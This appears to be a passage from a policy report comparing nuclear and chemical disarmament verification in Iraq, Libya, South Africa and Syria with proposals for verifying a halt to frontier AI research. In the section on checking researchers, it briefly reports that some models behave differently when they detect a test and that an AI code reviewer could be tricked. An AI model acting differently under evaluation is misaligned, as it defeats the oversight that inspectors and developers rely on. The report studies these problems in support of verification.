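Kelley describes the Iraqi rules as among the most intrusive ever imposed on a defeated state. Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality, equipment or length of stay. Western governments had followed Iraq's purchases for years, so inspectors could look for particular machines, sometimes by serial number. Military divers searched a river for the cooling pipes of a rumoured reactor, and a dam engineer checked whether a construction site was a cover for nuclear work. Neither search found anything suspicious, so the inspectors could rule out rumours that a team with fewer powers would have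 had to leave open.

Even so, "anywhere, anytime" access had limits. Inspectors drove themselves and did not announce where they were going, but Iraqis followed them by car and reported their direction by radio. Helicopter crews had to file flight plans in advance, which ruled out surprise. The inspectors used American maps that numbered the buildings arbitrarily, and Iraqi officials adopted those numbers when answering questions. When inspectors obtained documents that used Iraq's own numbers, the officials refused to say which buildings those numbers referred to.

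Iraqi officials once accidentally revealed a centrifuge site that Western intelligence had not known about. In 2014, Iraq reported some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds from Mosul, two years after the IAEA concluded that the country had no undeclared nuclear material.

Libya's case seemed closer to South Africa's, but inspectors had much less information. In December 2003 Libya gave up a failing programme and revealed Pakistani bomb drawings that Western intelligence had not known about. Two weapons engineers used the drawings to list the equipment Libya would have needed, then asked to see where it kept such equipment. The authorities agreed to almost every visit, usually by the next day. But Libyan government drivers took the inspectors everywhere, and every site that Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. The inspectors noticed this but had no outside information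 to challenge it. Libya quickly stopped cooperating once Britain and the United States had declared great progress and lifted sanctions.

Because South Africa cooperated, inspectors understood the scope of its dismantling within six months, while in Iraq they spent four years extracting admissions. Cooperation also gave them things that are hard to get by force, such as engineers willing to explain their own mistakes. But it left them dependent on their hosts' judgment of what was relevant. In both South Africa and Libya, most of the unanswered questions were ones the inspectors lacked the information or authority to press.

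The IAEA has a legal right to demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious site in a country under safeguards. Kelley counts only two attempts to use this right, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and considers it forfeited in practice. A government that refuses a special inspection can turn it into an international crisis, so the agency prefers to ask for a voluntary visit. An AI inspectorate would probably also rely on voluntary visits unless it had a strong legal right of access and a record of using it.

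### When inspection reveals too much

States sometimes refuse inspectors access even when they aren't cheating, because what inspectors see could tell a rival where the state's forces are, how well they work and how to attack them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without seeing more than the state can safely reveal. The paper finds that this condition often fails, drawing on evidence from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the two world wars, and the Cold War.

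In Iraq, many of the early inspectors came from the American intelligence community, and Western intelligence officers in Bahrain debriefed them when they left the country. Kelley writes that the United States, which also received the team's findings, bombed Iraq in 1998, and that Iraq responded by expelling the inspectors. A government in that position would have had reason to fear an accurate inspection even if it had nothing left to hide.

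South Africa had much less to lose from inspection. Its bombs were gone, and they had been crude versions of a 1940s design that every nuclear power had abandoned. It excluded delivery systems from inspection to protect its conventional forces. This suggests that giving up a weapon can be easier to verify than limiting it, because a state that has really given up a weapon no longer needs to keep its condition or location secret. This advantage disappears if the forbidden work takes place within an industry that the state is keeping.

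Where secrets remain, inspectors can try to answer one question without learning anything else. In South Africa they did this by limiting who saw the weapon designs. IAEA inspectors come from more than 100 countries without nuclear weapons and have no security clearance, so the agency and South Africa agreed that only Kelley would conduct interviews that revealed the designs. His American clearance prevented him from sharing them with the IAEA, so he gave the director general his findings without the technical details. According to Kelley, some inspectors from non-nuclear states still tried hard to get the design information.

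In Libya, the two engineers had one day with the bomb drawings before Britain and the United States took custody of them. They were not allowed to say publicly whether the design would work, and they reported only that it was consistent with an implosion weapon.

The information barriers of the Trilateral Initiative would have replaced the trusted person with a machine that compared the radiation from a closed container with agreed values and showed only a pass or fail. Even a figure as ordinary as the mass of the nuclear material could be sensitive. Kelley points out that if inspectors could match the mass to a particular type of weapon, they would learn something about the weapon's design.

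The host has to be sure that such a machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. These needs conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment.

Kelley was easier to accept than such a machine because the United States already had far better weapons than South Africa's, so an American could study them without learning anything his government wanted. A Pakistani or Iraqi engineer could have learned something useful to his. Similarly, an AI inspector poses little risk to the secrets of a country far behind the inspector's own, but a serious risk to those of the leading country.

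### Inside an AI laboratory

Chip counts and samples of training runs would miss research that uses little compute, such as testing new methods on small models or planning the next large run. If a state had promised to end frontier AI development, an inspector would therefore want to read research plans, code changes and internal messages, see which experiments staff were running, and ask them why. The inspector would also need to know which teams were improving existing models.

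These are the things a company most wants to protect. Guards can watch for large transfers of a model's weights, but a better training method may fit in a paragraph that an inspector can memorize. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a developer one year ahead could do with 100,000 chips what its rival needs 300,000 to do. An inspector who passed those methods to the rival would save it 200,000 chips, worth about 6 billion dollars at 2025 prices. Even methods that saved far fewer chips would be worth stealing.

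Access would also expose the company to attack, because inspectors would learn how a cluster is laid out, which software it runs and who administers it, and this is much of what a saboteur needs.

A government could exclude some things from inspection, as South Africa did. The obvious ones are customers' private data, the design of the best methods and classified military work. But each of these exclusions would be far larger than either of South Africa's two. A laboratory could move a forbidden project into the part of the building that handles defence contracts, and an inspector who asked to go in would be refused, as the team was at Somchem.

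### Whole-Lab Inspection

The boldest recent proposal accepts the exposure and would have the United States and China send human inspectors into each other's leading AI laboratories. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, call this Whole-Lab Inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. A week before the paper appeared, in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the message. Choussat and Khoja argue that governments do not need to wait for new tools.

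Inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could see roughly what a company's head of information security sees. Choussat and Khoja say that this would be simple to set up because most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could direct AI agents to search the records for possible violations and then follow up in person.

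The purpose is to slow AI development rather than end it, so the inspectors would enforce fairly detailed rules. To stop AI systems from designing their successors without human control, inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and forbid those agents to start training runs. To limit improvements to finished models, they could compare a model's abilities before and after further training and check what the training data was meant to teach. A complete ban on frontier work would be simpler to check in one respect, because inspectors would not have to judge which improvements were allowed.

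The most obvious objection is that each country would hand its trade secrets to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat systems, and states can bribe staff or break into networks. This argument is reasonable for individual ideas but weaker for everything a laboratory knows, because spies get fragments, some of them out of date, while an inspector would see the whole picture as it changed. The country that is ahead would also give away more than its rival, so it might refuse.

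Their comparison with nuclear arms control also overlooks a difference. They point out that Russia and the United States inspected each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads. Those counts did not teach either side how to build a better one. Reading an AI laboratory's code and messages would be closer to seeing the bomb drawings, which the IAEA would not let most of its own staff see in South Africa.

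Inspections could also make sabotage easier. Choussat and Khoja write that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow it down by sabotaging suppliers, corrupting training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. Inspectors would have spent months learning where such attacks would do the most damage. Choussat and Khoja would answer that the laboratories are very hard to defend anyway, but a government that believed this might first spend money on better defences, and in the meantime it would have no reason to show attackers where to strike.

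Inspecting known laboratories also does not reveal ones the inspectors have never heard of, like Circle in 1992. Choussat and Khoja would handle this by tracking chip sales and searching for data centres, much as Scher and colleagues propose. They think the two countries could "confidently measure" how many chips exist. That is too optimistic for chips already sold, given the scale of smuggling into China, but more reasonable for future production. Inspectors at known laboratories would help a little in finding secret ones, because they might notice if a group of senior researchers stopped turning up.

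The proposal barely addresses the practical problem of scale. If ten companies each hosted 20 inspectors for 250 days a year, the inspectors would work 50,000 person-days annually, about 17 times the IAEA's total in Iraq over five years. Most would need to be good enough at AI research to recognise a disguised experiment, and such people are scarce and expensive. AI agents could do much of the reading. But if the company supplied the agents, the inspectors would depend on their hosts to point out violations. If the inspectors brought their own, the company would have to trust foreign software with all its records. Russian and American engineers faced the same difficulty with the Trilateral Initiative's detectors, which are much easier to examine than an AI model.

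Whole-Lab Inspection seems workable between two rivals that are roughly equal and equally frightened, because each would learn the other's secrets in exchange for its own. A state that gave up the capability alone would be opening its laboratories to countries that were still racing, without seeing theirs. South Africa could be that open because the inspectors' governments had nothing to learn from its bombs. If a country gave up frontier AI while it was near the front, inspections would help its rivals build the systems it had decided not to build.

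Delaying access to research records would reduce the harm from disclosing them, because the methods they describe lose value as the field moves on. A state could give inspectors digests of the records on the day it stopped and open the records themselves two or three years later. Until then, inspectors would rely on chip counts, repeated samples of training runs and visits to the buildings. Military projects would need a longer delay, because an army may use the same targeting system for decades.

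## Scientists, insiders and whistleblowers

Inspectors can talk to a laboratory's staff straight away, even if they have to wait years for its research records. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as why a project stalled, and can tell inspectors about buildings that aren't on any list. But a state can't lock up this knowledge, and staff take it with them when they change jobs.

### What the South African engineers knew

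According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Armscor's bomb programme employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 worked directly on weapons, and only 20 built the devices. By 1989 the programme employed about 300 people, half of them on weapons. Only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship could get the necessary clearance. People inside the programme knew little about each other's work. Kelley writes that the Circle engineers who made magnets for uranium centrifuges had little idea what the magnets were for.

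In 1993 the IAEA could interview people who had worked on the weapons programme, and they could explain things that were not clear from the uranium accounts. South Africa said it had made about one bomb a year in the 1980s, but Kelley found that it completed none between 1982 and 1988. Engineers had dropped a dummy bomb and discovered that the impact could have set off a real bomb even if it was unarmed, so they stopped production to redesign the safety mechanism. The Y-Plant kept making HEU during the redesign. Without that explanation, inspectors might have suspected that South Africa had built bombs in those years and left them out of its declaration.

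Offhand remarks could also be revealing. South African officials all told the Institute for Science and International Security that they had never intended the bombs for military use. In 1993 an inspector asked the leader of the South African hosts about the range of a missile under development, a subject that was officially off limits. The host asked a colleague how far it was to Luanda, the capital of Angola, and gave the answer, about 2,200 kilometres, as the range. Kelley took this as a clear sign that South Africa had considered the warhead as a strategic deterrent. One remark is weak evidence of a government's plans, but surviving documents are unlikely to record it.

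Insiders also began leaking information about the inspections to the press as soon as the IAEA arrived in 1991. Newspapers first reported that South Africa had a stock of weapon-grade uranium, then estimated its size and described old weapons facilities at Pelindaba. These reports fed the ANC's campaign for disclosure, and de Klerk mentioned the press coverage in his speech. But the leaks followed the inspections, mostly concerned places the inspectors already knew about, and did not lead the IAEA to Circle.

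When Armscor moved the bombs' uranium to Pelindaba at night, it posted guards along the road. The guards drew the attention of local residents, and one demanded to know what was going on. Armscor withdrew the guards, and later shipments attracted less attention.

### How South African expertise reached the Khan network

Staff at Circle weighed the HEU to the nearest 0.1 gram every day before returning it to the vault. Keeping track of the staff was much harder once the programme ended. Armscor's sites became commercial businesses that never grew as large as hoped, and Kelley writes that the better-qualified people scrambled to find new jobs. Some of them, along with much of the equipment, went to a neighbouring company, Pretoria Metal Pressings.

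Others ended up working with the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. Kelley traces one route through the magnets used in centrifuge bearings. A 1993 sales brochure offered magnets far stronger than the United Nations allowed to be sold to Iraq. A private company bought the technology, which returned to the Atomic Energy Corporation later in the 1990s. In about 1999 the corporation formed a joint company with Tridelta, a German magnet maker previously associated with supplying Khan's network. The joint company went into liquidation in 2000, and no record shows what happened to its assets. Kelley, relying partly on interviews he conducted in 2004, says that sellers offered people and equipment from the magnet project to the network. Elsewhere he says only that the work "may have directly benefited" Khan. None of the convictions described below involved magnets, so this route is plausible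 but unproven.

The evidence is much stronger for a plant that South African engineers built for Libya. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the project began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman who managed Khan's dealings with Libya, offered a commission to Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa. Wisser's firm, Krisch Engineering, had imported equipment for the South African nuclear programme in the 1980s in breach of sanctions. He passed the job to Johan Meyer, who had worked on uranium enrichment for the government and now owned Tradefin, an engineering company near Johannesburg.

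Over about three years, Meyer's company built the pipes, pumps and valves needed to feed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the enriched product. In Libya, the finished plant could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for several bombs a year. Meyer's lawyer said his client never tried to hide the equipment, which stood two storeys high in an open part of the factory where visitors could see it.

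None of those visitors seems to have raised the alarm. In December 2003, after investigators found a trail of export records in Libya, the United States asked South Africa to look into Tradefin. Police found evidence only of a lathe that had passed through the factory, although the whole plant was there in 11 freight containers. They found the plant and trunks of designs from Khan's laboratory when they raided the factory in September 2004. Wisser had urged Meyer to melt everything down and burn the drawings. Meyer refused because, his lawyer said, he regarded the plant as "a work of art". After his arrest, Meyer quickly agreed to give evidence.

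South Africa then convicted two men. In September 2007 Wisser pleaded guilty to seven charges, according to the National Prosecuting Authority (2007). Three concerned Libya and four concerned Pakistan. For Pakistan, he had made and exported three autoclaves (heated vessels that turn a solid uranium compound into gas) and forged orders for vacuum equipment. The court gave him three years of correctional supervision and prison terms totaling 18 years, all suspended, and confiscated 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand. The Arms Control Association reported an 18-year prison sentence without mentioning the suspension. Daniel Geiges, the design director of Wisser's firm, was gravely ill with cancer and received a 13-year suspended sentence, according to Expatica (2008).

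The plea agreements secured Wisser's cooperation and avoided a trial that the Mail & Guardian said could have lasted three years and included highly sensitive evidence about the network. But they also kept much of that evidence out of public view, and it is still hard to say how many other South Africans took part.

Wisser was making autoclaves for Pakistan in 1994 and 1995, soon after the IAEA reported that its findings fitted South Africa's declaration. He was the kind of supplier that the inspectors had agreed not to ask about. In the 1980s his company in Germany had sent nuclear-related components to South Africa, and the German authorities revoked its right to export when they found out. If the inspectors had been free to trace suppliers in 1993, they might have come across him before he started on the autoclaves.

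South Africa kept its promise to give up nuclear weapons, but people who had worked for its nuclear programme helped Libya and Pakistan with theirs. The known links to Khan involved enrichment rather than bomb design, and there is no sign that the government approved of them. Writers on disarmament often call South Africa a case of "complete rollback", which is true of the bombs and, as far as anyone knows, the uranium in them, but not of the expertise and businesses that had served the programme.

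Visits to the old sites could not have revealed this. In 2004 the IAEA went back to six sites that had been part of the programme or could have supported it, but Tradefin was not among them. The agency interviewed staff again, found that the programme's equipment had gone to other industries, and saw no nuclear activity at the sites that could have supported a new programme.

### Why a few people matter more in AI

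An engineer who leaves a nuclear programme still needs tonnes of uranium and a plant to enrich it. AI researchers need chips, but the methods they know reduce the number required. Someone who remembers how to prepare the data and avoid the usual failures in a large training run could save a new employer months of expensive experiments.

Much of the research also needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a paper for MIRI, cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of those methods using fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform that many operations in under four days. A researcher would not have to declare a cluster of eight because it is too small for the draft treaty's register. Scher knows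 of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size.

Many ideas that work on a small AI model fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them with more chips, which makes the research easier to detect. Scher's estimates of how many people can do this research range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whom one counts, but he considers tens of thousands reasonable. He also guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If effort is proportional to headcount and there are 30,000 researchers to begin with, between 300 and 3,000 would continue, compared with the 300 people employed in South Africa's entire bomb programme.

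Scher considers a worldwide halt. If only one state gave up frontier AI, its researchers could move abroad and continue their work legally. The state would have kept its promise but strengthened its rivals, and it could hardly stop the researchers from leaving without holding them against their will.

### MIRI's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying a ban and groups them by what they target. Within each group he ranks them informally, weighing their likely effectiveness against their cost, difficulty and intrusion on privacy.

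| Target | Number of mechanisms | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that review code for violations | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

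Even the mechanisms at the bottom have some value, because Scher left out the least promising ideas. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. For declared organisations he prefers automated checks, which could search code and experiment logs and call in a person only when something looked wrong. Inspectors would have to make sure the checks covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI system doing the reviewing.

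He also rates the review of training runs highly, because a secret group with a few chips would eventually want a large data centre to make full use of its discoveries. Large data centres would be monitored, so inspectors could look there for unpublished, undeclared methods. The check would fail if the group had a large data centre of its own.

Some other verification methods offer little protection against a determined state. Employees from several departments could sign statements that no forbidden research was taking place, but Scher thinks a highly competent adversary would easily get round this. Testing models for unexplained improvements requires access to them, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. Most ways of checking what chips are doing still need substantial development. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify such a ban.

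### How likely is someone to talk?

The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of reporting it in a given year, the chance P that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the program in a given year. With 150 people, roughly the number working on South Africa's bombs in 1989, the chance of at least one report that year is 78 percent. With 20 people, the number who built the devices in the early 1980s, it is 18 percent.

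In South Africa, the chance that an employee would report the program in a given year must have been far lower than 1 percent. Circle employed between 100 and 300 people for about eight years, or very roughly 1,600 person-years, so a 1 percent chance would have produced about 16 reports. Apparently none of its employees exposed it. They had passed strict security checks, risked punishment if they talked, and had no international body to protect them.

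Proposals for whistleblowers in AI try to make insiders more likely to report violations. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Hussein Kamel, the most important insider to talk about Iraq's weapons, did so only after he had fled to Jordan.

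A government could also block messages to the inspectors or punish whoever sent them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that all employees visit the inspectors' premises for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The parties would agree beforehand that whistleblowers may describe the suspected violation and suggest where to look, but may not hand over copies of models, data or code. This seems a sensible way to protect trade secrets, since inspectors often need only an address.

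Baker and colleagues concede that such visits may be impractical for companies with around 100,000 employees, such as TSMC. An hour a year with each employee would take about 50 full-time interviewers, which an international agency could afford, so the main obstacle is probably the travel and lost work. Rivals might also plant false reports. Inspectors could treat a report as a reason to inspect a site rather than as proof, and an unnecessary inspection would do little harm.

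### Interviews, watch lists and their price

Inspectors can also approach people who have not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee such an interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but few people would admit to a secret project while an official from their own government was listening.

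Lie detectors would not solve this problem. The CIA requires polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. If inspectors test 10,000 researchers, 10 of whom work on a covert project, the test will flag 8 of those 10 and 999 of the others. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example more than 99 percent of the people investigated would be innocent.

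Keeping track of key staff is more promising. Interviewing each of the 300 people in South Africa's bomb programme for an hour a year would have taken one interviewer about eight weeks. But inspectors would also have had to interview enrichment workers such as Meyer and contractors such as Wisser, who had strong reasons to lie. For AI, inspectors could ask where the people who have led large training runs now work, check the answers with their employers, and look into any group that has moved to the same obscure company.

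The civil liberties objection is that the authorities would watch people for what they know rather than for anything they have done. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and official review of papers before publication. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, but few people outside weapons laboratories need that information. Hospitals, universities and ordinary software companies use the same basic methods as frontier AI developers, so a similar rule for AI would restrict far more people. A state could reduce the harm by monitoring only a few hundred senior researchers for a fixed number of years and giving them a right of appeal.

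In closed states the same measures would be less useful and more dangerous. Few people will report violations if their government reads private messages and punishes relatives, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the government has kept its promise. An open country would produce more reports, including mistaken ones, and could look like the worse offender. An agreement would also give a repressive government a respectable reason to monitor its scientists. Scher counts political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the major risks of his proposals, and considers whistleblowing one of the least intrusive measures.

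It is usually a crime for people who have worked on military AI to talk about their work. A government that wanted inspectors to believe it had ended a military AI programme would have to release the programme's staff from their secrecy obligations publicly and in writing. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

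### When AI agents do the research

These methods all depend on people having seen the work, but AI developers increasingly delegate research to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents at the company completed without help about 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the gain.

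Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This is unfortunate for verification, because someone who watches a training run overnight knows that it exists and roughly how large it is, and could tell an inspector. If agents do the watching, fewer people will have that information.

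OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If a covert project with 150 people made that trade, it would have 90 potential whistleblowers left. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one report would fall from 78 to 60 percent. With five people and many agents, it would be about 5 percent.

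Research at OpenAI has not reached that point. Staff still complained about the agents' research judgment. They said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For now, a covert project at the frontier would need skilled people who understood its purpose.

Two researchers can discuss a forbidden experiment on a walk without leaving a record, but an AI agent receives its instructions as text, which a computer can store. Inspectors could search those records, and Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. However, users can disguise their requests, and inspectors could search only the chips they know about.

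Scher concludes that most AI research currently requires both experts and compute, but that compute alone will be enough once AI systems are good enough at the research. Former staff would then be little help in finding a secret project that started after they left. A government that wants others to believe it has given up frontier AI would therefore do better to stop while people still direct the research, and to preserve its AI agents' instructions and logs along with its training records.

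## Why political change made South Africa's claim believable

As far as anyone knows, nobody who worked on South Africa's bombs exposed them while the apartheid government was firmly in charge. In April 1994 the ANC won the country's first democratic election and could question the people who had built them. The transition made South Africa's account easier to believe for three reasons, which people often conflate but which don't carry equal weight. The government no longer had a use for the bombs, the opposition would soon be able to expose a lie, and foreign governments were glad to accept the account.

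### A weapon that had lost its purpose

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, South Africa meant to use its bombs to get Western governments to join a war on its side. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would privately tell Western governments, above all the United States, about the bombs. If they still did not help, it would announce the bombs publicly or test one underground. Officials took the threat seriously because Cuba had about 50,000 troops in Angola in the mid-1980s, and one official said South Africa could not have stopped a larger Soviet effort there.

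In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on a phased Cuban withdrawal, and the Berlin Wall fell eleven months later. After that, South Africa no longer faced a Soviet threat it could demand Western help against, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending its isolation.

This explains why a president would give up the weapons, but the organisation that made them was still expanding. In 1989 Armscor was finishing a new complex near Circle, called Advena, that could have produced two or three weapons a year. It planned to replace the seven existing devices by 2000 with ones that aircraft, and probably missiles, could deliver. Some officials also thought the bomb had helped South Africa diplomatically. They believed that foreign intelligence had spotted the shed over the Kalahari test shaft, and that the alarm had led Western governments to press for the Cuban withdrawal. De Klerk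 and his advisers had a motive to disarm, but the people who had custody of the uranium did not share it, and a few officials who disagree with their president are enough to run a covert programme.

South Africa's motive for disarming did not give it a reason to tell the truth. After the last uranium left Circle, workers took out walls and broke up the concrete floor of the uranium section. An Armscor official told the institute that they wanted the room so clean that they could plausibly deny the programme had existed. Several of them did not expect the government to ever reveal it.

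### Keeping the bomb from the ANC

A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. De Klerk legalised the ANC on 2 February 1990, released Nelson Mandela nine days later, and signed the order to dismantle the bombs on 26 February. The ANC's friendly relations with Libya and Cuba also worried the American government. In his 1993 speech, de Klerk instead cited Angola, Namibia and the end of the Cold War. The dates fit both explanations, since the end of the Cold War had also made it easier for him to negotiate with the ANC.

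The uranium is evidence against the idea that de Klerk mainly wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC, which would still inherit the HEU and with it the means to build another one. To deny it that option, he could have sold the HEU to the United States, where officials were considering a purchase in early 1993, but he left it at Pelindaba.

If fear of the ANC did play a part, it should slightly reassure a verifier. A government that distrusted its successors would have been unlikely to hide a bomb in a state building they would soon control. The remaining danger would have been officials passing HEU to someone outside the state, such as the armed far-right groups that opposed the elections. The uranium accounts offer some protection against that, but the political change offers none.

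### An opposition about to take over

The ANC had been asking questions for months before de Klerk's admission. In his speech he complained that the accusations were "beginning to take on the dimensions of a campaign". Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science and technology policy, described apartheid South Africa as a high-tech laager (a defensive ring of wagons) with nuclear weapons as its guarantee. Many ANC members believed that the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans. That belief gave them good reason to search for any bomb de Klerk might have kept back, and the institute reports that the ANC kept raising questions after welcoming his announcement.

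Political change affected the government's incentives before the election as well as after it. De Klerk was negotiating his own party's loss of power, so he had to assume that his opponents would soon control Armscor, including its records and staff. They might have exposed a lie told in March 1993 within a year or two.

Once in office, the ANC never reported a hidden bomb or stock of HEU. It kept South Africa in the NPT, helped persuade other members to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and in 1996 signed the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It also turned down American requests to give up the country's HEU, so it was not simply doing what foreign governments wanted.

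How much the ANC's silence proves depends on how likely it was to find something:

P = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Here h is the probability, before the election, that the old government had hidden a bomb, d is the chance that the new government would find it and say so, and P is the probability that a hidden bomb exists given that nobody has reported one. If h was 10 percent and d was 70 percent, the lack of a report lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If d was only 20 percent, P is still about 8 percent.

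d may not have been very high. Officials had shredded most of the papers. Few people in the ANC had nuclear training, and Stumpf still headed the Atomic Energy Corporation in 1995, so ministers depended on the same experts as before. De Klerk served as deputy president until 1996. Only a handful of people might have known about a hidden device. South Africa's other secret weapons programme gives some idea of how much the new government could find out.

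### Project Coast

Project Coast was the apartheid military's chemical and biological weapons programme. It began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and worked through front companies that looked like private laboratories. Its scientists developed tear gases and incapacitating drugs, and prepared poisons and bacteria for assassinations, including anthrax in cigarettes.

South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme went through the same political transition as its nuclear weapons, under the same president and with the same opposition waiting to take over. But Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, points out that only the nuclear part underwent international verification. South Africa ended the chemical programme before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, and the convention's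 inspectorate did not open until 1997. The biological work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa had ratified in 1975 but which has never had inspectors.

The new government learned about Coast slowly. The American and British governments raised it with de Klerk shortly before the election and then with Mandela. They were especially worried about Basson's trips to Libya. Mandela's government put Basson back on the military payroll, partly to keep an eye on him, and did not make the programme public. In January 1997 police arrested him for selling ecstasy and then found trunks full of Coast documents at the home of an associate. Officials had believed that the project's only surviving records were technical files on discs in a state vault.

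The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on Coast in 1998. Government lawyers asked for closed sessions because the evidence might help others make such weapons, but the commission held the hearings mostly in public. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

The military said an aircrew had dumped the remaining chemicals and drugs into the sea in early 1993. No independent witness could confirm what was in the containers. Historians know a good deal about what Coast's scientists did from the arrest, the hearings and the trial, but nobody can show that all the stocks and bacterial cultures are gone.

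The transition helped expose Coast, a secret programme, but only after several years and partly through an unrelated drug case. The new government also had reason to be discreet, because details of poisons are dangerous whoever publishes them. It would have been just as uneasy about publishing bomb drawings. Without the IAEA's uranium accounts, there would probably be a convincing history of the nuclear programme but little proof that it had ended, as with Coast.

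### What new governments found in Libya and Syria

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, soon after Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his unconventional weapons. He declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, watched Libya destroy part of it. Rebels overthrew him in 2011, and that November the new government reported a stock he had not declared. Inspectors had been visiting Libya for more than seven years by then, and in January 2012 they confirmed that the stock included artillery shells filled with mustard.

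In Syria, inspectors had long suspected gaps in the government's declaration. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW specialists identified 26 problems in its declaration, 19 of which were still open when Assad fell in December 2024. His air force had also kept using chemical weapons. The new authorities promised to help find what remained, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the programme, though Assad had declared fewer than 30. The search is difficult because the country went through 13 years of war, many of the scientists left, and Israel bombed suspected chemical sites within days of Assad's fall.

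The Libyan and Syrian cases both support the idea that a new government will expose its predecessor's lies, but they also show that this prospect doesn't deter a ruler who expects to stay in power. Gaddafi and Assad planned to rule for life, so the risk that a successor would open the depots did not affect what they declared. De Klerk knew who would succeed him and roughly when, which is rare and is the strongest political reason to believe him.

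A successor's openness may not last, either. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge biological weapons programme that broke its treaty obligations, and agreed to let American and British experts visit the sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never let the experts into its military biological laboratories.

### Why nobody believed Iraq

Foreign governments had several reasons to welcome South Africa's account. NPT members were to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and South Africa was an example of a country that had built bombs and then joined. African governments wanted a nuclear-free zone in Africa, and Western governments wanted the negotiations with the ANC to succeed. These reasons are not evidence that the account was true, but they affected how governments treated the gap in the Y-Plant's uranium balance. The IAEA did not publish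 how much of the gap remained in September 1993, and no government seems to have pressed for the figure.

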